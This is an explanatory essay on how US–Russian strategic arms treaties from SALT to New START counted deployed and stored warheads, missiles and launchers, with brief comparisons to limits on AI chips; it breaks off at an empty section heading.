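# Counting deployed or stored weapons in strategic arms treaties, and active or idle chips in AI agreements

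## Warheads, missiles and launchers, and what it means to deploy them

Since 1972 the United States and Russia (the Soviet Union until 1991) have made agreements that limit their long-range nuclear weapons. Each agreement limits how many of a certain type of object, such as missile launchers or warheads, a country may have in a stated condition. That condition was usually deployment, meaning that the weapon is where its owner can use it, such as a missile in its silo or a warhead on that missile. The limits mostly did not cover weapons in storage. The drafters of proposed AI agreements face a similar choice, since a limit on computing power can cover only the AI chips that are running or every chip that a country or company holds.

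A large share of the world's nuclear weapons is in storage. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate since updated to 2026, estimates that military stockpiles hold about 9,745 warheads, of which some 3,912 are on missiles or at bomber bases. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. As Sunny (2026) noted in *Trump, Putin and Xi Control 11,000 Nuclear Warheads*, the two countries still had no binding limits on their strategic arsenals when their presidents met China's in Shenzhen in November.

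### The three objects

A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. American engineers use the word only for weapons built to fit a particular missile and call those dropped from aircraft "bombs", but *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on the stockpile, uses "warhead" for both, as does most writing on arms control. On a ballistic missile, each warhead sits inside a re-entry vehicle, a casing that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. Each re-entry vehicle holds exactly one warhead, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, so inspectors can count warheads by counting re-entry vehicles.

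The delivery vehicle is the missile or aircraft that carries the warhead to its target. Three kinds make a weapon "strategic": intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are launched from land and have ranges above 5,500 kilometres; submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs); and heavy bombers. In American usage, everything else is nonstrategic.

The launcher is whatever the missile is fired from: a silo in the ground, a tube in a submarine, or a large vehicle that can move about by road or rail. A submarine shows how the three nest. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a paper for the US Congress, described an Ohio-class submarine of the day with 24 missiles aboard and eight warheads on each. That is 24 launchers, 24 missiles and 192 warheads in one hull. (Bombers don't fit the scheme very well. A bomber has no separate launcher, and treaties have had to make special rules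 for it.)

Warheads, missiles and launchers can each exist without the other two. Factories keep building missiles after every launcher is full, because the armed forces need them for test flights and to replace old ones. A submarine in overhaul has launchers but no missiles. The Soviet SS-17 and SS-18 rose out of their silos before their engines lit, which left the silos fit for another missile. According to Lowenthal, American intelligence agencies were still arguing in 1982 about how fast Soviet crews could reload them. Warheads are the easiest of the three to keep separately. Neither the United States nor Russia typically keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Pakistan keeps none of its warheads on its missiles.

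### One warhead from assembly to dismantlement

Technicians assemble American warheads for land-based missiles at the Pantex Plant near Amarillo, Texas. The United States ended production of new weapons in 1991, so for the past 35 years this has mostly meant rebuilding old ones. A guarded truck takes each warhead to a depot or a missile base, where it goes into a storage bunker. The stored warhead is a complete, working weapon, but it has not been deployed.

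How a stored warhead is maintained depends on whether it belongs to the active or inactive stockpile. Some of its parts wear out in a few years, including the batteries, the neutron generators and the supply of tritium, a radioactive gas that decays. In active warheads, the military replaces these parts on schedule to keep the warheads ready for use. In inactive warheads, staff remove the tritium and may leave the other short-lived parts alone until someone decides to reactivate the warhead.

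A missile warhead is deployed only from the time a crew mounts it on a missile (uploading) until a crew removes it (downloading). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the plain meaning of "deployed" as "ready to be launched", so a weapon attached to a usable missile qualifies, but one in a warehouse with no quick way to launch it does not. Kristensen and colleagues also count bomber weapons stored at bomber bases as deployed, while New START counted one warhead per bomber regardless of how many were stored nearby, so their estimates are higher than the treaty's figures.

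A warhead can be deployed more than once. To check for ageing, the United States takes random samples from its stockpile, usually 11 for each family of warheads. According to the Department of Defense, a crew downloads the chosen warhead from its missile and uploads a spare in its place. A third warhead comes out of inactive storage to replace the spare. The sample goes to Pantex, where technicians take it apart, test it and may then rebuild it and send it to a depot as an inactive warhead. The process changes the state of three warheads but leaves the number on missiles the same.

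Other warheads come off a missile, or never go on one, because the government wants them in reserve. The United States calls such a reserve a hedge. It insures against a defect that disables a whole type of warhead or missile, and against a change in world politics that makes the government want more weapons ready. Hedge warheads can be active or inactive, and US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, sets deadlines for returning them to service, a process called reconstitution. An active hedge warhead may have all the same parts as a deployed one and differ only in where it is kept.

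Dismantlement, the last stage, is slow. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2006), which builds and dismantles American warheads, divides it into four steps. Retirement removes the warhead from the stockpile on paper. The warhead then goes to Pantex and waits in storage. Disassembly separates the high explosive from the nuclear material, and the warhead remains a weapon until this is done. The last step is disposition of the parts. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that 1,342 retired American warheads are still intact, and that roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from disassembled warheads remain in storage at Pantex. Even a count of "every warhead" therefore needs a rule for when an object starts and stops counting as a warhead.

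### Several warheads on one missile

Early ballistic missiles carried one warhead each. American planners thought this wasteful because missiles were expensive and took up a lot of space, according to Time's *Busload of Megatons*. They turned first to a missile that dropped three unguided warheads in a cluster, and then to the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. The top of a MIRVed missile is a small manoeuvring stage, called the bus, which releases its warheads one at a time above the atmosphere, at different speeds and in different directions. Some of these missiles can strike targets 1,500 kilometres apart, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) on the technology. The United States deployed its first MIRVed ICBM in 1970 and its first MIRVed SLBM in 1971, and the Soviet Union had both by the end of the decade.

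A missile able to carry seven warheads can fly with three, and its owner can add the other four later if the warheads exist. According to Lowenthal's paper, the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles, each reportedly carrying at most three warheads, or 1,650 in total. It had tested the missile with as many as seven. Loading seven on every missile would have raised the total to 3,850, an increase of 2,200 without any new missiles or silos.

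This is the main reason arms controllers worry about breakout, which means exceeding a treaty's limits faster than the other side can respond. Lowenthal had in mind secret breakout, a hidden build-up large enough to upset the strategic balance, and he pointed out that disarmament makes this easier, because it takes fewer extra weapons when the permitted forces are smaller. A country can also do it openly, by leaving a treaty or waiting for it to expire, and then uploading the same warheads onto the same missiles.

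### Four things a limit can cover

A treaty can therefore limit any of at least four things: launchers, deployed missiles, deployed warheads, or every warhead a country owns. An invented arsenal shows how much these counts can differ.

Suppose a country has 110 silos, of which 100 hold a missile and ten are empty. Each missile can carry four warheads but carries one. Another 300 warheads and 20 spare missiles are in storage. The table gives the four counts for this arsenal, then again after the country does one of two things with its stored warheads.

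| What the limit covers | At the start | After uploading all 300 stored warheads | After dismantling all 300 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Deployed missiles | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deployed warheads | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| All warheads owned | 400 | 400 | 100 |

The country in the middle column can fire four times as many warheads as it could at the start, though its launcher and missile counts are unchanged. A limit on deployed warheads would cover this upload but would not reflect the dismantling in the last column, the only change here that destroys anything. A limit on all warheads would reflect the dismantling, which reduces the total from 400 to 100, but a country holding 400 could put every one of them on a missile without changing the count.

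A limit on deployed warheads restricts what a country could fire today, while a limit on all warheads also restricts what it could fire after some weeks or years of work. If a treaty caps deployed warheads at 100, a country with 100 deployed can keep another 300 in storage as a hedge. If the treaty caps all warheads at 100, the country has to give up those 300 to keep the 100 it has deployed.

The 20 spare missiles do not appear in any of the four rows. Ten of them could go into the empty silos, which would raise the number of deployed missiles to 110. This would matter a good deal if the country also had more warheads to put on them.

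The objects also get harder for an outsider to count further down the table. A silo is a large fixed structure in the open. A warhead on a missile is hidden by the nose cone, and a stored warhead is in a guarded bunker with other secret items.

### Why the agreements of the 1970s counted launchers

The first US–Soviet limits came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. Under the Interim Agreement of 1972, both sides promised to build no more ICBM silos, which held the United States to 1,054 and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The agreement also capped missile tubes on submarines, but it did not limit warheads.

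Negotiators chose to count launchers largely because they could check them. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agreement gave neither side the right to send inspectors, so compliance rested on satellites. Missiles and warheads would have been much harder to track from orbit. Lowenthal wrote that analysts could watch raw materials arrive at a missile plant and see the shifts change, but could not tell what the plant was making unless they saw it come out. Once a missile was in its silo, only physical inspection could reveal how many warheads it carried. Crews could make even the removal of a launcher obvious. For a silo, they pulled out the cables, cut the power, blew up the structure and filled the hole with earth. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) finds that the later treaties also concentrated on delivery systems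 because those are comparatively easy to observe.

The agreement froze launchers but did not limit warheads, so each side could grow by putting more warheads on the missiles it had. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, blames the talks for hastening the spread of MIRVs. It cites estimates that each side had about 2,200 ICBM warheads in 1975 and that the Soviet figure more than doubled over the next five years. "Hastening" seems about right, but "causing" would be too strong. The United States had already put MIRVs on its missiles before the 1972 agreement, and according to the article, both countries would probably have adopted them at some point anyway. Edward Rowny, an American general who took part in the next round of talks, complained in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that "launchers don't kill".

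SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 and the United States never ratified, tried to address warheads without requiring inspectors to look at them. If a side had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, the other side would presume that every missile of that type carried the largest number tested. This rule can greatly overstate the number of warheads on missiles. The invented arsenal above would count as 400 deployed warheads even though its missiles carry only 100. As Lowenthal saw, under a limit on warheads its owner would then have good reason to load the other 300, since they would count anyway.

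Three later treaties drew the line in three further ways:

- **START I**, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994 to December 2009, counted deployed missiles and bombers and assigned a number of warheads to each.
- **The Moscow Treaty**, signed in 2002 and also known as the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty or SORT, limited warheads alone. It ended in February 2011, when New START replaced it.
- **New START**, signed on 8 April 2010 and in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026, limited deployed warheads by the number actually on each missile, and limited launchers whether or not they held one.

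## START I: limits on spare mobile missiles and where they could be kept

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The US Senate approved it on 1 October 1992, and it entered into force on 5 December 1994, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Its main limits applied only to deployed weapons, but it also capped the number of spare missiles each side could hold for mobile launchers and restricted where each side could keep spare missiles of every kind.

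The treaty text (State Department, *START Treaty*) allowed each side a total of 1,600 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, with 6,000 warheads attributed to them. No more than 4,900 of those warheads could be on ballistic missiles, including at most 1,100 on mobile ICBMs and 1,540 on "heavy" ICBMs, a class that only the Soviet Union had. Each side had seven years to reduce its forces to these levels, in three stages.

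The US government's commentary on the treaty, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, is available from the Federation of American Scientists. It lists 2,246 delivery vehicles and 10,563 warheads for the United States in September 1990, and 2,500 and 10,271 for the Soviet Union. The limits therefore required each side to cut its counted warheads by a little over 40 percent.

### Why an empty silo counted as full

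An annex to the treaty, the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, defines a deployed ICBM as one that is in a deployed launcher or "is considered to be" in one. The second half of that definition mattered because every deployed launcher counted as holding one missile, and every silo was a deployed launcher unless it was for testing, training or space launches. Taking a missile out of its silo therefore left the total unchanged. To avoid counting the missile twice, the treaty treated it as still in the silo as long as it stayed on the base and no other missile took its place.

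START I counted new launchers early. A silo counted as holding a missile once workers had dug the hole and poured the concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. A submarine's tubes counted from the day the submarine first entered the water.

Under START I, a truck or railcar launcher without a missile could be a "non-deployed mobile launcher", which put it outside the limit of 1,600. The treaty had no such category for ordinary silos or for the tubes of submarines in service. This difference explains much of how the treaty treated spares.

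### Counting warheads by multiplication

For START I, the two governments agreed on a number of warheads for each existing type of missile and multiplied it by the number of missiles of that type deployed. The Soviet SS-18, a heavy ICBM, counted as ten warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s in 1990, which counted as 3,080 warheads, and the treaty cut the force to 154, or 1,540 warheads. These totals would have been the same if Soviet crews had secretly removed half the warheads from every missile.

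As under SALT II, each missile of a new type was counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles that the type had carried in a flight test. A manoeuvre for releasing a re-entry vehicle counted towards that number even if nothing was released. Each side had to broadcast its test data, mostly unencrypted, and hand over the tapes so that the other side could check the number.

A country might still test a large missile with very few warheads to get a low warhead count for that type, so the negotiators set a minimum. It was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the weight it can send towards a target), divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type and rounded down. The Federation of American Scientists commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a 100-kilogram re-entry vehicle. Forty percent of 1,100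 is 440, and 440 divided by 100 is 4.4, so the missile counts as carrying at least four warheads. On modern missiles about half the throw-weight goes to re-entry vehicles, but Soviet negotiators insisted on 40 percent because some of their designs were less efficient.

The attributed number was also the most re-entry vehicles a missile could carry when tested or deployed. Each side could make ten inspections a year to count the re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles. Missiles could therefore legally carry fewer re-entry vehicles than the treaty counted, but not more. The one old exception was some Soviet SS-11s, whose three re-entry vehicles could not aim at separate targets and were counted as one.

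The rules for bombers, by contrast, undercounted weapons. Up to 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although the treaty let them carry 20. Up to 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each and could carry 16. These bombers could therefore carry 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons that didn't count toward the treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads. A bomber armed only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it carried. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-10*, on the treaty meant to follow START I, described the 6,000 limit as applying "theoretically", which seems fair.

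The invented arsenal of the previous section, with its 110 silos, shows how far this could drift from the real numbers. If the agreed number for its missile were four, START I would have counted 110 deployed missiles and 440 warheads, although the country has only 100 warheads on missiles and owns only 400. (Gaps of this kind are one reason the same American force later came out much larger under START I's rules than under the Moscow Treaty's.)

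### Taking warheads off the count

START I gave countries credit for removing warheads from their missiles. Each side could lower the number of warheads attributed to some existing missile types, by up to 1,250 warheads in total at any one time.

The United States could use its allowance on the Minuteman III and two other missile types. The Soviet Union could use its own on the SS-N-18, a submarine-launched missile, and two others. The two governments had agreed in 1987 to count each SS-N-18 as carrying seven warheads, but in late 1990 the Soviet government announced that it had already reduced every one to three and destroyed the seven-warhead front ends. The treaty listed the missile with three warheads and charged the other four against the Soviet allowance.

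For types other than these two, the rules were tighter:

- The reductions could not exceed 500 warheads in total at any one time.
- No missile could lose more than four.
- If a missile lost more than two, its owner had to destroy the platform that held the re-entry vehicles and fit a new one.

For the Minuteman III, the owner had to replace the platform however many warheads came off. Heavy ICBMs were not eligible at all.

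The platform rule was meant to slow uploading. If a Minuteman III is cut from three warheads to one but keeps its old platform, a crew can fill the two empty places as soon as someone brings warheads from a bunker. If the missile gets a new platform with only one place, the air force must first manufacture and install a three-place platform. Doing that for several hundred missiles would take a production programme, which the other side would have a better chance of noticing. The numbers could be large, since cutting Lowenthal's 550 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have removed 1,100 warheads from the total.

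A missile other than the Minuteman III that lost only one or two warheads could keep its old platform. The only barrier to putting the warheads back was then a legal one, since START I barred each side from raising a missile's attributed number again. A country that had decided to cheat or leave the treaty could have put them back quickly.

The protection was also weaker than it looked, because the treaty never defined "platform". According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the negotiators did not try to agree on a more exact definition, each side could decide for itself what to destroy, and the treaty had no procedure for checking that it had done so. Inspectors could count the re-entry vehicles on a deployed missile but had no right to watch the old platforms being scrapped.

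Each side could also store the warheads it removed from missiles. Rowny complained about this too in his interview with the US Army Corps of Engineers. By his account, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the SS-24, a missile that could travel by rail, as five warheads instead of ten "while holding on to the extra weapons". The final treaty ruled out that cut because a missile could lose at most four warheads, leaving the SS-24 with at least six. But it did not require either side to destroy any warheads, so Rowny's complaint also applied to the reductions it permitted.

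Two smaller rules supported the others. Missiles of the same type with different attributed numbers of warheads could not share a base, so inspectors there had only one number to check for each type. And once a country had reduced an existing ICBM to, say, six warheads under the tighter rules, it could not give any new type of ICBM more than six. Otherwise, it could have lowered its warhead count by downloading the old missile and then put the spare warheads on a new one.

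### What Article IV limited

The limits on things that were not deployed are in Article IV. The table gives the numerical ones.

| What Article IV covered | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Nondeployed missiles for mobile launchers | 250, of which 125 for rail launchers |
| Nondeployed mobile launchers | 110, of which 18 rail launchers |
| Spare missiles at the maintenance facility of a mobile-missile base | 2 of each type based there |
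| Spare launchers at the same facility | 2 for each type |
| Spare missiles at a silo base | 2 of each type with 6 sets of loading equipment, or 4 with 2 sets |
| Mobile launchers at training sites | 40, with dummy missiles only |
| ICBMs and SLBMs at test ranges | 35, falling to 25 after seven years |
| Test launchers | 45, falling to 40 after seven years |
| Training launchers | 60 |
| Space-launch sites that used ICBMs or SLBMs | 5, with 20 launchers in all |
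| Vehicles that could reload a road-mobile launcher | 30 |
| Storage and repair sites for missiles | 50 |
| Nonnuclear, training and former heavy bombers | 75 |
| Test bombers | 20 |
| Missile submarines in dry dock within 5 km of a base | 2 |
| Items put on museum display after signature | 20 each of launchers, missiles, canisters and bombers |
| Journey of a nondeployed missile or mobile launcher | 30 days |

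Most of these limits closed a particular loophole. A test range has working missiles and launchers, so without a cap a country could have built up a second force there and called it a test programme. Space launches needed a limit for the same reason, since an old ICBM that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. Submarines in dry dock were exempt from warhead inspections, so without a limit a country might have kept half its fleet there.

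According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the limits on missiles and launchers were meant to prevent a side from reloading its launchers quickly after firing and from adding uncounted launchers and missiles to its deployed force. The second was the main danger with mobile missiles, because a spare missile loaded on a spare truck becomes another deployed weapon without needing a silo or submarine. Spare missiles at a base's maintenance facility therefore had to be stored separately from the spare launchers there.

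The caps on missiles and launchers together limited this kind of breakout. A country with 250 spare missiles but only 110 spare launchers could add at most 110 missiles to its force at once, and the other 140 would be reloads. With the mobile missiles that the Soviet Union had in 1991, that meant at most 18 SS-24s on rail launchers, with ten warheads each, and 92 SS-25s on road launchers, with one each. These would carry 272 warheads in total, less than 5 percent of the 6,000 that the treaty allowed. A country that had used its whole downloading allowance could, in principle, add back up to 1,250 warheads, so the spare mobile missiles were a much smaller risk.

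The cap of 250 was not very tight. At the end of the 1980s the Soviet Union had 267 mobile missiles deployed, 243 on road vehicles and 24 on trains, so it could have kept nearly one spare for each. Even so, this was the only provision in START I that could force either side to destroy ballistic missiles. A country could retire a silo missile, blow up the silo and put the missile in a warehouse. If it retired mobile missiles and the number in storage went above 250, it had to destroy the excess. (The negotiators then exempted the SS-25. If the Soviet Union retired the whole type, it could keep as many as it liked, though the rules on where to keep them still applied.)

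### Distance, time and the ban on rapid reload

Article IV also restricted where a nondeployed missile could be. It had to be at the maintenance facility of an ICBM base, a submarine base, a loading site, a production plant, a repair or storage site, an elimination site, a test range or a space-launch site, or in transit between two of these places. Transit could last no more than 30 days, which stopped a country from keeping missiles permanently on the move.

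Most sites that held spare ICBMs, namely those for production, repair, storage, loading and elimination, had to be at least 100 kilometres from any base for the same type of missile. A new site for spare silo missiles had to be at least that far from silo bases of any type, and test ranges and space-launch sites had to be at least that far from every ICBM base. Without this separation, a country could have kept dozens of reloads just outside a base's fence, which would have defeated the purpose of the limit of two or four inside it. The negotiators exempted a few existing sites, including two Soviet storage sites, at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha, that were too close to the launchers they served.

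These rules made violations easier to prove. To show that a country has 251 spare missiles, an inspector has to find and count all of them. To show that a missile is somewhere it should not be, an inspector has to find one. The Federation of American Scientists commentary makes this point about the motors of mobile missiles: a single motor at the wrong site would have been a violation. (Some draft AI agreements would restrict where chips can be kept for similar reasons.)

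The limit of 50 storage and repair sites also helped the inspectors. Each side could make 15 inspections a year to check the other's declared data. If a country could declare any number of warehouses, the other side would learn very little from 15 visits. Neither side had more than ten such sites in 1990, so the limit left room for many more.

Article V also barred both sides from carrying out or testing "rapid reload", or building equipment for it. The term meant loading a new missile into a silo less than 12 hours, or onto a mobile launcher less than four hours, after the previous one had left. This addressed the old American worry about the silos of the SS-17 and SS-18. The ban was hard to verify because rapid reloading might happen only in a war, so much of the practical limit on it came from the caps on spare missiles, loading equipment and reload vehicles. A country with two spare missiles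 at a silo base could refill only two silos, however fast its crews were.

The definition did not mention submarines. Submarine bases could hold any number of spare SLBMs, and no rule set a minimum time for reloading a submarine in port.

Article IV came closest to regulating stored warheads by requiring storage areas for bomber weapons to be at least 100 kilometres from the bases of nonnuclear bombers and from bomber training sites. Soviet negotiators had asked for this to match the rules on ICBMs. The rule had no means of verification, and American officials thought it would have little practical effect.

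### Following a mobile missile from the factory

A cap of 250 is useful only if each side can estimate how many spares the other has. Satellites could not count missiles in warehouses, so the treaty set up a chain of records that began at the factory.

The first link was continuous monitoring, which let each side station monitors permanently at the plants where the other assembled missiles for mobile launchers. The Soviet plants were the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant in Russia and a plant at Pavlograd in Ukraine. The monitors could put up barriers, buildings and equipment around the perimeter and at the exits, and they inspected the containers, launch canisters and vehicles that came out. They did not need to see the production line. A missile became subject to the treaty's limits when it first left the plant, so the monitors could count new missiles at the exits.

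The monitors also needed to know that no one was assembling missiles elsewhere. First-stage motors with their nozzles attached could leave the plant only as part of an assembled stage or missile, or for an agreed exhibition. Each side could inspect certain other plants if it suspected secret assembly there. The Soviet plants open to these inspections were at Zlatoust, Bershet' and Petropavlovsk.

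Each mobile missile carried a unique identifier, which was its production serial number or a copy of it, applied by the owner with its own technology. Inspectors could use the number to tell a declared missile from an extra one, and a country could not easily show them the same missile at two sites. The owner also had to give notice when missiles moved and reissue its full data every six months. It destroyed missiles by an agreed procedure, which the other side could watch.

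Silo and submarine missiles were not tracked this way. They carried no treaty serial numbers, and no foreign monitors were stationed at the gates of the plants that made them.

The United States accepted the same system at home, although it never deployed a mobile ICBM. It had planned to put the Peacekeeper, a ten-warhead missile, on trains, and the treaty classed the Peacekeeper as a mobile type even though every deployed one was in a silo. Spare Peacekeepers therefore counted towards the American limit of 250, and the Soviet Union had the right to station monitors outside the Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah.

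### Why only the mobile spares had a cap

The treaty set no overall limit on spare silo or submarine missiles. *START I*, the second part of the American legal analysis, says they "are not numerically limited" when nondeployed, and that the negotiators therefore wrote no detailed procedures for destroying them. The owner only had to make them inoperable, by any method it chose.

The American commentary states this difference without giving a reason for it, but the counting rules suggest one. A spare silo missile could be deployed only if there was a silo to put it in, and silos are large, fixed and slow to build. Each silo already counted as holding a missile, and a spare could serve as a replacement or a reload but could not increase the number of missiles ready to fire at one time. The same was true of submarines and their tubes. The treaty's limits on launchers therefore also limited,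 in effect, how spares could be used.

This argument does not hold for mobile missiles. Their launchers are vehicles that can drive away or go under a roof, and the Federation of American Scientists commentary gives this mobility as the reason for the separate rules on where deployed mobile launchers could be. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in marked areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. If the other side asked, the owner had to open the garage roofs within 12 hours so that satellites could see in. These measures gave each side a reasonable count of the launchers it knew about, but the other side could still hide one. A hidden launcher would need a missile, so a limit on missiles, backed by a count at the factory, was a second safeguard against hidden launchers.

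Two details of the treaty fit this explanation. Article V barred both sides from converting submarine missiles for use on mobile launchers, so neither could use its unlimited stock of spare submarine missiles to get around the limit on spare mobile missiles. The article did not bar them from putting submarine missiles in silos, which would be counted anyway.

The limits on spare mobile missiles and where they could be kept also fit American aims for the treaty as a whole. In his message sending the treaty to the Senate, held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, Bush put stability in a crisis first. He wanted to reduce the Soviet incentive to strike first, and he listed strict limits on deployed ballistic missiles among the most important means. A missile stored 100 kilometres from the nearest launcher would be of little use in a surprise attack.

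START I addressed the danger of a country reloading a silo base within hours or days, but it did much less about a country willing to take months. Spare silo and submarine missiles, which a country could legally stockpile without limit, would matter in a longer war or after the treaty ended.

### Where the rules left room for dispute

The commentary anticipated disputes over the launch canisters in which Soviet ICBMs travelled. A canister counted as holding a missile from the day it left the plant until its owner fired the missile or removed it for destruction. Canisters holding training dummies did not count and could legally be anywhere, but they look identical to the others from orbit. If a satellite photographed what seemed to be an illegal missile at an undeclared site, the owner could answer that it was a dummy, but would then be expected to prove it, perhaps by offering a special visit.

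Questions like this went to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the two sides met to settle disputes and adjust the rules. The commission could not impose a decision on either side, but it did change some details of the treaty. For example, according to a note in the State Department's text of the treaty, the commission's Agreement No. 45 modified the limits on launchers at space-launch sites.

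Some gaps were deliberate. Space-launch sites were closed to inspectors, even though they could hold working missiles. Either side could also suspend inspections by announcing an "operational dispersal", during which its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers left their bases. The treaty did not limit how often dispersals could happen or how long they could last. Each side could therefore have stopped the other's inspections in a crisis, when a breakout was most likely.

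New START, which replaced START I, did not keep its rules on spare mobile missiles, including the cap of 250. The New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* objected that a Russian mobile launcher could now travel with any number of reloads.

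## The Moscow Treaty: a limit on "operationally deployed" warheads

Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002. It had fewer than 500 words, while START I is about 700 pages long. Its only limit was that each side could have no more than "1700-2200" strategic nuclear warheads by 31 December 2012, which in practice meant no more than 2,200. The treaty did not define a strategic nuclear warhead. The Arms Control Association pointed out at the time that the text did not specify whether the limit covered deployed warheads, reserve warheads or both.

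### How each side got its own definition

The figures came from the Nuclear Posture Review, a study of American nuclear forces that the Bush administration finished in November 2001. On 13 November, Bush announced that the United States would reduce its "operationally deployed strategic nuclear warheads" to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. He did not want a treaty. The Congressional Research Service report *Nuclear Arms Control* says he offered to put the promise on paper but thought a handshake would be enough. Putin, who wanted a treaty, proposed the same day to cut "strategic offensive arms" to a third or less, and on 13 December he suggested 1,500 to 2,200 warheads for each side.

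Article I of the treaty tied the limit to these three statements by requiring each side to reduce its warheads "as stated by" its own president on those dates. Bush had said "operationally deployed", so the United States could count only those warheads. Putin had not explained what he meant by a warhead, so Russia could count whatever it chose. Secretary of State Colin Powell confirmed this in written answers to senators, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002). Russia never said publicly which warheads it was counting, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*.

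American negotiators had proposed a detailed definition, but the two sides did not agree on it, so the United States adopted it for its own count. It covered:

- re-entry vehicles on ICBMs in their launchers;
- re-entry vehicles on SLBMs in their launchers aboard submarines;
- nuclear weapons loaded on heavy bombers or stored at heavy bomber bases.

The definition counted bombs stored in bunkers at bomber bases but not missile warheads stored in bunkers at missile bases, even if their old silos were nearby. The United States rarely keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so counting only loaded weapons would have put the bomber force's total close to zero. The definition also left out "a small number" of spare warheads at bomber bases. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked how the government would tell these spares from the counted weapons at the same bases, Powell answered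 that it had not yet decided how many spares there would be. Russia could also choose its own number of spares.

Powell argued that this method gave a truer picture than START I of the warheads available "immediately or within days". He was right about missiles. START I would have counted 440 warheads in the invented arsenal from the first section, while the American definition counts the 100 that are on missiles. But START I's inflated figure had the advantage of already covering any stored warheads the country might load later, since it owns only 400 warheads in total.

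### What Russia proposed for stored warheads

Negotiations began in January 2002, soon after the administration reported that it planned to store warheads it removed from its forces. Russian officials objected that the United States could put them back and exceed the limit fairly quickly. They called for "irreversible" cuts and the destruction of the stored warheads.

Accounts differ on how hard Russia pressed for warheads to be destroyed. The Congressional Research Service, relying largely on newspapers, reports that Russia at first insisted on it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, also writes that Moscow gave up earlier proposals for guaranteed destruction. Powell told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Russian officials had made such demands in public, but that their negotiators never proposed any measure for dismantling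 warheads. His version is probably the better guide to the formal talks, since he was writing to senators who had asked for parts of the negotiating record. In any case, by mid-March the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had accepted that warheads could stay in storage "for some period of time".

Russia then tried to solve the problem through the counting rules. It reportedly wanted the treaty to count every missile and bomber at the largest number of warheads it could carry, whatever it actually carried. Each side could then lower its count only by destroying missiles or bombers. This was stricter than START I, which let each side take up to 1,250 warheads off its count by downloading missiles (removing some of their warheads).

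The proposal would have dealt with stored warheads without anyone having to inspect them. Suppose the invented arsenal has to meet a limit of 100 warheads. It already does under the American method, which leaves out the 300 warheads in storage. The Russian method counts its 100 missiles as 400 warheads, because each missile can carry four. To get down to 100, the country has to destroy 75 missiles and the silos that could hold them. It may still own all 400 warheads, but its 25 remaining missiles can carry only 100 of them, so it has no way to deliver the other 300.

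To check this, the other side needs to count silos, submarines and bombers, which satellites can see, and to know the most warheads that each type of missile can carry. It doesn't need to know how many warheads are in storage. To use those warheads, the country would have to build new missiles and silos, which takes years and is hard to hide. (The proposal would have done nothing to stop a thief from taking a stored warhead, and it did not cover shorter-range weapons.)

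Counting this way would have caused serious problems for the United States. It planned to keep 14 missile submarines with 24 missiles each. At eight warheads per missile, the most that START I allowed on a Trident, those submarines alone would have counted as 2,688 warheads, well over the limit even without ICBMs or bombers. The administration also wanted to use some submarines and bombers for conventional weapons. The Navy was converting four more submarines to carry them and did not want to cut out the launch tubes. The Air Force used its nuclear bombers to drop ordinary bombs, and Powell estimated that replacing their weapons-dispensing equipment would cost billions of dollars.

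These objections were reasonable, but the administration's main one was that it wanted to be able to redeploy the warheads. By the end of April it had made clear that it would keep both its delivery vehicles and an unspecified number of stored warheads. Russia apparently gave way in early May, and Bush announced the treaty on 13 May.

Russia had reasons to accept a weak agreement. Its missiles were ageing and it had little money to replace them. The Congressional Research Service estimated that Russia might have 2,064 strategic warheads within ten years if each year it built 30 new three-warhead missiles, but only 1,624 if it built ten single-warhead ones. A treaty at least required the United States to make reductions too, and it gave Russia equal status. Some Russian commentators still complained that their country would have to scrap its weapons for lack of money, while the United States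 kept spare warheads and missiles with room for them.

The two governments could not agree on a name for the treaty either. The English title refers to "Strategic Offensive Reductions" without naming what is to be reduced, reportedly because American officials thought the word "arms" would imply that the United States had to destroy some. Russian grammar requires a noun after "offensive", so the Russian title refers to the reduction of "potentials".

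### One force under several counting rules

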